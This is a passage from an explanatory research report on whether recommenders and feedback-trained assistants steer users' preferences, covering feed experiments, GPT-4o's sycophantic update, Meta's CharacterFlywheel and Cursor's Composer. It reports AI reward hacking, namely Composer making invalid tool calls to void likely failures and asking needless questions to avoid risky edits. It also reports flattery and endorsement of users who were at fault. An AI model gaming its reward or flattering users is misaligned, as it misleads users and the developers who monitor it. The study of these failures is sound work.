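Two groups saw the same 50 comics in different orders. For 40 people the genres alternated, and the other 38 saw one genre at a time, ten comics each. If tastes were fixed, the two groups should have given each genre about the same average rating. Alternation raised the average for liberal cartoons by 0.57 points (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84), for conservative cartoons by 0.45 (0.16 to 0.74) and for the family comic by 0.29 (0.04 to 0.55). The differences for the other two genres could easily be due to chance.

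These intervals are probably too narrow. The researchers calculated them by resampling individual ratings, which ignores that some people score everything generously. The range of total scores they report suggests that participants' average scores had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. With about 40 people per group, the standard error for a typical genre would then be at least 0.25, and the largest difference would be little more than two standard errors from zero.

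The contrast between light and heavy readers is more convincing. Light readers, who read comics less than daily, rated every genre 0.55 to 1.48 points higher when the genres alternated, while daily readers rated every genre 0.39 to 0.69 points higher when it came in a block. Averaged over the five genres, the effect of alternation differed by about 1.5 points between the two groups. That is around three standard errors even after allowing for generous and harsh raters, although each subgroup had only 16 to 23 members. For light readers, the gap between the two orders also widened with repetition in four of the five genres, which a difference in generosity would not produce.

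Light readers may have been getting bored, as in the boredom models, while daily readers may have come to like a series more as they read it. An optimizer that treated both groups alike would serve one of them badly. But the experiment lasted under half an hour, and nobody checked whether participants liked any genre more or less the next day. In the group that saw the genres in blocks, readers were also most tired when they reached the last genre. These results show that ratings depend on what people have just seen, but not that their tastes changed lastingly.

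Four other groups got their comics from bandit algorithms that learned from each reader's own ratings. The best algorithm averaged 6.5 points per comic, compared with 6.3 for the alternating order, which involved no learning. A recommender that starts with no data evidently can't do much with 50 ratings from one person, even on a nine-point scale.

Afterwards, participants were right at least 90% of the time about whether they had read a particular comic. They were right only about 70% of the time about whether they had rated a comic five or higher, and only 58% if they had read the genres in blocks. Guessing would be right half the time. Someone whose ratings drifted over a session might therefore not notice.

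### Changing people's feeds at random

Political attitudes are easier to study over longer periods because researchers can survey people before and after changing their feeds. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to the summary in Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, the switch substantially changed the political content that people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

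Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found something similar for video recommendations in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, which reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They built an imitation of YouTube and slanted its recommendations to create "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes", which critics blame for radicalising viewers. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and then answered surveys. The slanted recommendations substantially changed what people watched, but the researchers detected no polarising effect on their attitudes.

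Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, formerly Twitter, is the strongest evidence that a deployed feed can change political opinions. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. About 76% of the 4,965 participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default. Working without X's cooperation, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

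To measure exposure, they asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. On average, posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 14.6% of the chronological feed, while the share of liberal posts was only one percentage point higher. The algorithmic feed had a smaller share of posts from news organisations (11.3%, compared with 26.7%) and a larger share from political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5%).

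Among the roughly 1,200 participants who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25) and made them more likely to follow conservative accounts. An index of their answers to all the questions on policy and current events also moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). Turning the algorithm off for people who were used to it had no significant effect on engagement or opinions. The table shows the averages behind some of these results.

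| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of policy priorities that match Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Find the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

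The people who stayed on the chronological feed differ from the other three groups, which look much alike. This may mean that seven weeks on the algorithmic feed brought newcomers roughly to where its long-term users already were, and that turning the algorithm off didn't reverse the change. But the match could partly be a coincidence, because long-term users of the two feeds also differed in age, education and race.

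Gauthier and colleagues propose that the effect lasts because the algorithm shows people posts from accounts they don't follow, and some people start following those accounts. They then keep seeing posts from those accounts after the algorithm is turned off. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was nine percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in those of people who had not (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). This could also help explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, where the researchers had turned off an algorithm that people were already used to.

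The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have had unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, that explain some of the difference between switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off. Reweighting the two groups to match on age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove that difference.

However, a combined measure of party loyalty and affective polarisation (how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other) changed by less than 0.01 standard deviations. The estimate is precise enough to make an effect of more than about 0.04 unlikely. The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents. Democrats also saw more conservative posts, but their opinions hardly changed. This comparison is tentative because the sample was too small to test it reliably.

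In a 2025 experiment that Gauthier and colleagues cite, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts on X up or down if they expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. This changed users' affective polarisation, meaning their feelings towards the other party. X's own algorithm did not, so evidence that a feed can be designed to have this effect doesn't show that a company's actual ranking has it.

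The next table sorts the experiments by what they measured.

| Experiment | Exposure | Behaviour on the platform | Ratings, attitudes or beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed predictions (Cosley and colleagues, Adomavicius and colleagues) | Researchers changed the displayed number | Not measured, apart from ratings | Ratings moved towards the prediction |
| Comics (Liu, Zhou and colleagues) | Same comics in a different order | Not measured, apart from ratings | Ratings depended on the order |
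| Facebook and Instagram, algorithm off | Changed | Engagement fell | No detectable change in political attitudes |
| Imitation YouTube (Liu, Hu and colleagues) | Changed | Viewing changed | No detectable polarisation |
| X, hostile posts moved up or down | Changed | Not the main question | Affective polarisation changed |
| X, algorithm on (Gauthier and colleagues) | Changed | Engagement and conservative follows rose | Opinions shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, with no change in partisanship |
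| X, algorithm off (Gauthier and colleagues) | Changed | No significant change | No significant change |

### What short experiments can miss

A 23-minute experiment can rule out large immediate effects on attitudes, but it provides little evidence about slow ones. Suppose a participant watched four videos in that time. In Dean and Morgenstern's model of preferences, with the step size used earlier, four recommendations of the same item raise a user's affinity for it from 0.10 to only 0.15, but 32 raise it to 0.90. A survey after the fourth video would probably detect no change, even if further recommendations would eventually change the user's taste completely.

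Seven weeks may also be too short to detect a slow shift. The confidence interval for the opinion index on X implies a standard error of about 0.043. If a feed moved opinions by 0.01 standard deviations a week, the shift would be 0.07 after seven weeks, and an experiment with that standard error would miss it nearly two times in three. After a year at the same rate, the shift would be 0.52, more than four times the effect Gauthier and colleagues found. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

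Many participants have also used the platform for years. If an algorithm has most of its effect early on, a later experiment will produce little further change, and switching the algorithm off will reveal only the effects that wear off quickly. Gauthier and colleagues note that studies in which people left Facebook altogether did find political effects. Deactivating it in 2018 reduced polarisation. Deactivating it during the 2020 election reduced reported net votes for Trump, but that result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

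Short experiments can also overstate lasting change. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed people at the end of the seven weeks, while they were still using their assigned feeds. Some of the shift in opinion may reflect that week's feed content and might fade as the news moved on. The accounts people had started to follow are better evidence of a lasting change, but in behaviour rather than opinion.

### Selection and influence

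A recommender is supposed to show people what they already like, so recommendations and tastes will be correlated in a platform's logs even if the recommender never changes anyone's preferences. This is true even of logs that cover years and millions of people.

Suppose 10% of a site's users already like conspiracy videos. The recommender learns this and makes such videos half of their recommendations, compared with 2% of everyone else's. About three-quarters of the site's conspiracy recommendations then go to people who liked these videos from the start. An analyst would find that heavy exposure goes with a taste for the videos, and could easily conclude that the exposure caused the taste.

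The same difficulty arises with the participants on X who never changed feeds. Among those who stayed on the algorithmic feed, 23.4% found the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological one. This gap doesn't establish whether the feed changed anyone's mind, because the chronological users were also older and more likely to have been to college. Random assignment avoids this problem by giving similar people different feeds.

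Researchers can use observational data to compare what people choose with what the recommender would have given them. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) reports on one such study. Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of the study, says that someone who followed YouTube's recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than people typically do. This suggests that radical viewing results more from users' own choices than from the current recommendations.

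That finding is about exposure and doesn't show where the users' choices came from. If earlier recommendations had given someone a taste for radical videos, she might now search for them herself, and the comparison would count her viewing as the result of her own preferences. The accounts that people on X kept following are an example. Someone who looked only at their later chronological feeds would think the extra conservative posts were entirely the users' own choice.

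### Has an algorithm learned to do it?

None of these experiments shows an algorithm learning to change its users. In most of them, the researchers decided how the system would behave. They picked the false predictions, slanted the video recommendations and wrote the rule that moved hostile posts. In the comics experiment, the evidence that ratings changed comes from the two fixed orders, not the bandit algorithms. Those algorithms assumed that tastes don't change, so they weren't designed to exploit a change, and nobody tested whether they did.

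X's feed is the closest case because it was a working commercial algorithm. Turning it on raised engagement, which is something like approval, and shifted users' opinions. But the experiment doesn't show that the change in opinion caused the rise in engagement. People may have used X more because the posts were livelier, and the content of those posts may have shifted their opinions as a side effect. The effect could also reflect choices by X's owner and staff. Gauthier and colleagues say that it depends on the platform owner's preferences.

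A company that chose between the two feeds on engagement alone would quickly pick the algorithmic one, and so shift its users' opinions, even if that shift contributed nothing to engagement. By the usual standards for a test, about 800 users on each feed are enough to detect a difference in engagement of 0.14 standard deviations.

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable and manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The X experiment has since measured how a real feed influences opinions, but not whether a recommender learns to exert such influence because it increases its reward. Testing that would require two recommenders that differ only in their reward, one trained on the next click and the other on clicks over the following months. The company would randomly assign users to one of the two and regularly offer both groups the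 same neutral menu to measure their tastes. If the tastes of users with the long-term recommender moved further as its training went on, and the shift accounted for its extra clicks, the recommender would have learned to steer.

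## Deployed assistants that are trained on user feedback

Companies that train assistants on their users' reactions don't appear to have run that experiment either. But OpenAI, Meta and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have each described what their models learned from live users, how long a training cycle took and how they noticed problems.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains each update to ChatGPT's model with several reward signals at once. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these signals reflect, among other things, whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Engineers test many small training changes separately and then combine them into one update. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, about one every ten weeks.

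The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' feedback can favour agreeable replies, so the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

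Changes to the training that each pass a test on their own can easily fail when combined. Suppose a flattering reply scores one point below a frank one on the primary signal, and three changes each add 0.4 points to the flattering reply's score. The frank reply still scores 0.6 points higher after any one change, but with all three the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher, and training pushes the model towards it.

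Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI chose between candidate versions. Users preferred the replies of a version that employees called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh a few experts' impressions against measurements from users, and it chose HH based on the measurements.

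The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot said it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday 28 April began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

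The A/B test and the public reaction don't necessarily contradict each other. An A/B test measures averages, so mild approval from most users can outweigh strong dislike from the few who post about it.

It isn't clear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published during the rollback, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI's fuller account a few days later described a combination of changes that included the thumbs data. Separating their effects would require retraining the model with one change left out at a time, and OpenAI has reported no such test.

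The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, so the behaviour had built up over at least two updates. A company that compares each candidate only with the version already in use can approve a series of small changes without noticing their combined effect.

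Users' preferences had also shaped GPT-4o well before April. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that Altman put ChatGPT's popularity ahead of more ambitious projects. People who worked on the training told them that OpenAI asked ChatGPT users millions of times a day to compare two replies, and trained on a distillation of their choices. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people choose between two models' answers. Some employees warned that relying too much on users' choices could make the model unsafe.

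OpenAI still uses signals from users. In August 2025, it said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats returning as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But a return visit is as ambiguous as a thumbs up, since people also come back to something they have grown dependent on. That December, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". OpenAI told Schechner and colleagues that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balances this feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

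### Fifteen generations at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest public account of a system that a company repeatedly retrained on its users' conversations. The model plays the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more after it, 19 to 41 days apart.

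Meta's goal was engagement, which it measured by breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days in the test week on which a user is active. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who are active at all. For each test, Meta typically gave the new version to a random 10% of traffic and the current version to another 10%, and compared them after seven days.

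Meta couldn't tell from a week's activity which replies caused it, so it trained on substitutes. The main one was a reward model fitted to trained annotators' judgments of which of two replies was more engaging. Meta also built models that predict what a user will do after a reply, such as continuing the conversation within ten minutes or leaving a thumbs up.

The table shows how each version after the launch changed engagement compared with the previous version. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the new version's reply higher than the previous version's.

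| Version and release date | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8, 19 August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9, 11 September | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10, 30 September | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11, 25 October | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12, 25 November | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13, 5 January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
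| V14, 14 February | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15, 25 March | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but their detailed results show that only six did. V8's breadth fell slightly, possibly by chance, and V12's depth fell. Four versions (V10, V11, V13 and V14) improved both measures by more than chance would explain.

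If every gain lasted and the gains multiplied, the eight versions would have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74% in seven months. Some of this improvement came from adding pictures rather than from learning which replies people like. V9 introduced pictures on request, which accounted for all of its 1.7% gain in breadth. In V10, characters began sending pictures unasked, which Nie and colleagues call the main reason for that version's improvement.

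V12 had the highest win rate on users' conversations but the worst effect on users, whose engagement fell in the seven-day test. On conversations from Meta's internal testing, the reward model more often scored the older version higher. This gap between the two win rates suggested why engagement fell. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed V12 towards kinds of replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably, so a higher score no longer meant a more engaging reply.

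After V12, Meta adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The table gives this rule little support, because V11 and V14 both exceeded 65% on user traffic and were among the most successful versions. A large difference between the two win rates may be a better warning, since it was 27 points for V12, 11 for V14 and 3 for V11. But one clear failure is not enough to determine where a threshold should be.

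### Why Meta stopped short of training on thumbs

Nie and colleagues found four biases in the models that predict users' reactions. Users often give a thumbs up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so an optimizer trained on predicted thumbs would learn not to ask the woman with the savings how long she could manage without the money. Thumbs up, like hearts, tend to come as a conversation ends, so the predictor gives higher scores to flattery and farewells.

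The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and making pictures. A model that predicts ratings can exploit this by recognising the type of conversation instead of judging the reply. It also gives too much weight to how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns.

Nie and colleagues attribute V12's failure to overfitting and don't present these biases as an explanation for it. They cite both the biases and the failure as reasons for keeping the predictions out of reinforcement learning.

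Meta still uses predictions of thumbs up and of continued conversation to help choose training examples. The system generates several replies to a prompt, ranks them, and adds the best one to the training set if its score is high enough. When a model writes four replies, picking the best can make any kind of reply at most four times as common in one cycle. Over eight cycles, the maximum increase is about 65,000 times, enough to take a kind of reply from one in a million to one in fifteen. Real growth would be much slower, because the chosen replies make up only part of the training data.

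Meta trained two copies of one model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. The first copy's depth was 10.6% higher and its breadth 1.6% higher. Reward models went out of date quickly. One that Meta trained on judgements up to 23 September 2024 agreed with annotators' choices in live chats 61% of the time for that batch, but only 50% of the time for the batch of 18 October. That is no better than guessing, so continued training against the September reward model would soon have been training on noise.

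A habit can also become more common without being rewarded. In one experiment, Meta removed emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues think the model was imitating earlier turns in the conversations it trained on. A flattering tone could presumably build up in the same way, with each version of the model copying the last.

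Han and colleagues did use predicted reactions directly as a reward when they trained a different Meta chatbot on heart reactions. Their predictor learned from a million examples, including 100,000 hearts. At one heart per thousand messages, collecting that many takes about 100 million messages. Training the chatbot then took one or two days on 256 processors. Across ten earlier model versions, the predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts, so even very sparse ratings can be enough to forecast approval accurately. But the predictor was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. The version that gained 28% more hearts scored 16% lower for helpfulness and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

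### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor retrains far more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains Composer, an AI agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Cursor collects billions of tokens from live sessions, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and tests the result. Each cycle takes about five hours. At that rate, a company could release more than 130 versions in the four weeks between ChatGPT's March and April updates.

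In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often with this training. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response time fell by 10.3%.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. One was to make invalid tool calls, such as a malformed request to read a file, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so these failures didn't count. For example, if success earns 1 point and failure loses 1, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time can expect −0.4 points from attempting the task and 0 from a discarded example. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures.

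In the other evasion, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so code it hadn't written couldn't lower the reward. Some questions are useful, but this reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. Meta's thumbs predictor had the opposite fault and discouraged clarifying questions. The direction in which an optimizer errs can depend on minor details of how engineers turn people's reactions into numbers.

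Before Composer, Cursor used the same approach for Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Cursor, and learns from which suggestions people accept. ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* gives the length of each learning cycle as 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor reports that the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so people accept about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of typing. The acceptance rate rose because Tab showed fewer suggestions that people would have rejected. Programmers benefit from having fewer interruptions, but a chatbot that raised its approval rate by avoiding difficult subjects would be less welcome.

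### Whether users expose the tricks

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities to cheat, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats scores higher, but real users are trying to get something done and react badly, so each attempt is in effect a bug report. Cursor's Federico Cassano also says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect a fake environment and then tries tricks that earn reward there.

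The argument works well for code that won't run, because the programmer finds out within minutes, but less well for Composer's needless questions. Users' reactions contributed to the reward that encouraged those questions, and engineers caught the problem only by watching the rate of edits.

A reward based on users' reactions captures only what users have noticed. Jackson and colleagues also reason, correctly, that raising a reward must produce a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. But someone may keep an edit only because they haven't found the flaw in it, and the student programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment often missed flaws even when paid to find them. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. If someone finds a flaw after two weeks, Cursor could have released more than 60 newer versions by then.

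Cursor expects future agents to work alone for hours, so users will judge a finished result instead of single edits. It predicts this feedback will be rarer but clearer. That should help with programs that users can run and test, but much less with advice about a restaurant, where the result that matters is two years away.

GPT-4o's users quickly exposed flattery that anyone could recognise from a single reply. The March version had also been sycophantic, but it caused no comparable outcry, and OpenAI restored it to fix the problem. Users are good at catching behaviour that is obvious and annoying, but successful steering is neither obvious nor annoying, because it leaves the user content with the reply.

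### Ratings are plentiful, cycles are not

OpenAI has not published how many ratings it collects. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI. If each user received ten replies a week and rated 0.6% of them, as Google's developers did, ChatGPT would collect roughly 30 million ratings a week. At that rate, collecting the 12,000 ratings needed to establish a two-point gap between two common styles would take about four minutes.

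Rare behaviour takes longer to assess, even on this scale. Detecting a two-point advantage for a rarer style takes 2,900 ratings, which would arrive in an hour and a half if the style appears in 1% of replies, but would take nearly two years if it appears in one reply in a million. A large service can therefore learn about common behaviour almost at once, but the number of update cycles limits how fast it can learn about much rarer behaviour.

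| System | Feedback from users | Scale | Time between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Thumbs and choices between two replies | 500 million weekly users | About ten weeks on average |
| CharacterFlywheel | Thumbs up and continued conversation, alongside annotators' choices | Millions of interactions | 19 to 41 days |
| Composer | Responses to the agent's work | Billions of tokens per cycle | As little as five hours |
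| Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Over 400 million requests a day | 1.5 to 2 hours |

If each update made a behaviour ten times as common, it would take four updates to go from one reply in a million to one in a hundred. That is about 40 weeks at GPT-4o's average pace and 11 to 23 weeks at CharacterFlywheel's. Updates made every five hours probably change a model much less than updates made every ten weeks. But even if each five-hourly update made the behaviour only 10% more common, the same increase would take 97 updates, or about 20 days.

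Short cycles also leave less time for people to object. OpenAI's experts had time to try HH and say it felt off, but the company overruled them. A company that releases several versions a day has to rely mainly on automatic tests, which can catch only problems that someone has thought to test for.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model on users' follow-up messages, which could remove the need for ratings. The method compares the model's original reply with what it would have written if it had seen the user's next message, and trains the model towards the second. Training on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, improved scores on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following without harming other abilities. Users also send follow-up messages far more often than they leave ratings.

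Such messages can also mislead. If the woman with the savings writes "You've convinced me, I'll sign tomorrow", her message shows that the encouragement worked, but not whether the assistant should have encouraged her. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) argues that a user's reply may not be a reliable basis for lasting change, or may justify a change only in certain situations. It proposes a training method meant to limit each change to those situations. Both methods learn from logged conversations, and neither yet runs as a live service.

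### What the companies did not measure

The three companies measured ratings, return visits, messages sent and edits kept, but none reported how its training changed users' beliefs. These cases therefore show that training on live feedback can quickly produce behaviour the developers didn't want, but they don't show that any of the models learned to steer users. Composer's evasions worked by changing which attempts counted, so they didn't require changing anyone's mind. People may have returned to HH because they enjoyed the flattery or because it had persuaded them that their ideas were brilliant. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, affirming replies pleased people and changed their judgements, but OpenAI's A/B test recorded only approval.

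Whether assistants change their users' preferences is just as uncertain. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less agreeable. Many users were angry, and one described the loss of the old model as losing a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. These users may always have wanted a warm and admiring chatbot, or months of using one may have given them a taste for it, and nobody can tell which without knowing what they wanted beforehand.

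The most troubling evidence about beliefs comes from individual cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot had told one of them, an accountant, that he was living in a simulated reality. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some would have been ill anyway, and without a comparison group the figure doesn't show how many the chatbot had affected.

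A company could find out by comparing users of two versions. If an update doubled the share of users with such signs from 0.07% to 0.14%, a test with about 34,000 users of each version would have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, so an ordinary A/B test could easily include enough. But the increase would be far too small to show up in their average rating, and some of those affected might be giving the chatbot a thumbs up.

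## Training and monitoring choices that limit steering

A company that trains on its users' ratings can act at each step of the update cycle to make steering less rewarding, slower to learn or easier to notice. Most of these measures limit something users value, such as personalised advice or quick improvements.

### Lighter ratings and smaller steps

The simplest way to limit steering is to give users' ratings less weight relative to other rewards. Suppose flattering advice scores eight points higher than frank advice in users' ratings and two points lower on a separate reward for accuracy. If the two weights add up to one, flattery gets the higher total reward whenever ratings carry more than a fifth of the weight. Below that, training favors frank advice. But if the accuracy reward scores both replies the same, as with a prediction about a friend's restaurant, flattery gets the higher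 total at any ratings weight above zero.

Giving ratings a small weight then only limits how far the model moves. In training with a KL penalty, halving the weight has the same effect as halving η. In the earlier example, where the optimizer can recognise susceptible users, training with η at 20 raised the share of replies that steer those users from 1% to 97%. With half the weight on ratings, the share would reach 36%, and with a quarter, 7%.

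Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule for weak optimisation. For a given prompt that contains a false claim,

change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

where β is the strength of optimisation (η in the example) and p is the share of the starting model's replies that agree with the claim. If agreeing earns more on average, even the lightest training increases it. A starting model that almost never agrees changes little, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. The rule can fail when optimisation is strong, because a few agreeing replies with very high rewards may come to dominate. A cautious update could therefore reduce sycophancy while a bolder one, trained on the same rewards, increased it.

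Shapira and colleagues propose penalising agreement just enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. The penalty acts directly on the approval gap, but someone has to recognise which claims are false. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores replies on named behaviours, so a developer can see how much each behaviour counts. The reward model still rewarded sycophancy when it was fitted to preferences from a model following a constitution that discourages sycophancy. Penalising sycophancy instead made the trained model's verdict on a text depend less on whether the user had praised the text.

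The other rewards can favour agreement too. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model against automated judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, emphasising these values had produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

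Whose preferences the developer collects also matters. When a user made an invalid moral claim, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 23 percentage points. Annotators recruited across five countries for another dataset chose the less agreeable reply slightly more often. The two groups judged different replies, so the contrast is only suggestive.

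If a developer caps how far each update can move the model, the number of cycles steering takes to spread depends on whether the cap is measured from the previous version or the original model. Suppose steering has an eight-point advantage and η is 20, so a fully trained update multiplies the odds of steering by about five. If each update can move that far from the previous version, steering goes from one reply in a million to one in a hundred in six cycles. If the developer always measures from the original model, steering stays at about five replies in a million, but the cap also limits every improvement that users want. Meta's ceiling on win rates compares each version with the previous one, so it slows cumulative drift without stopping it.

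### Hiding who the user is

Williams and colleagues' model could single out a susceptible 2% of users because it could recognise them. A developer can hide the information that would identify such users, including names, profiles and memories, from the reward model. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) suggests that some reward models use profiles poorly. Three reward models scored identical replies differently when given a description of the user, and describing the same distressed user raised one model's scores and lowered another's.

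In the earlier example, a one-point drop in approval among the 98% of users who weren't susceptible was enough to keep an optimizer from steering if it couldn't tell users apart. This protection weakens as susceptible users become more common. If 25% are susceptible and steering still raises their approval by 40 points, approval among the others has to fall by more than 13 points to prevent steering.

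In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when many users want validation and the model isn't given information about which ones do. They trained a chatbot on simulated users' emotional reactions and varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave it 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly. Each increase of ten percentage points in that share raised the chatbot's rate of endorsing people who were at fault by three to four points. With no validation-seekers in training, the rate stayed at about its original 34%.

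Asking the chatbot for honesty barely helped. In runs where a quarter or half of the users wanted validation, its endorsement of people at fault rose by 11 points when they had asked to hear the truth and by 13 points when they hadn't. The chatbot could still distinguish people at fault from others as well as before, but it had become more willing to endorse anyone.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the emotional reward with a rating from a model that saw only the conversation, not the user's goal. At least three-quarters of the effect remained, probably because users' wishes still showed in how they responded. When the chatbot itself knew the goal during training, it endorsed validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with everyone else. Hiding the goal therefore spread the flattery across all users. Zhang and colleagues suggest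 adding users who reward being challenged, which would change the average approval gap. Their attempts to penalise endorsement gave different results from run to run.

Hiding traits from the reward model makes advice less personal. If the reward model isn't told that the woman with the savings is about to retire, it can't reward a reply for taking that into account. A company could still show her profile to the chatbot, but this risks making the chatbot agree with her when it shouldn't. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a matching user profile placed just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement, though not in every model.

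### Ratings after the outcome

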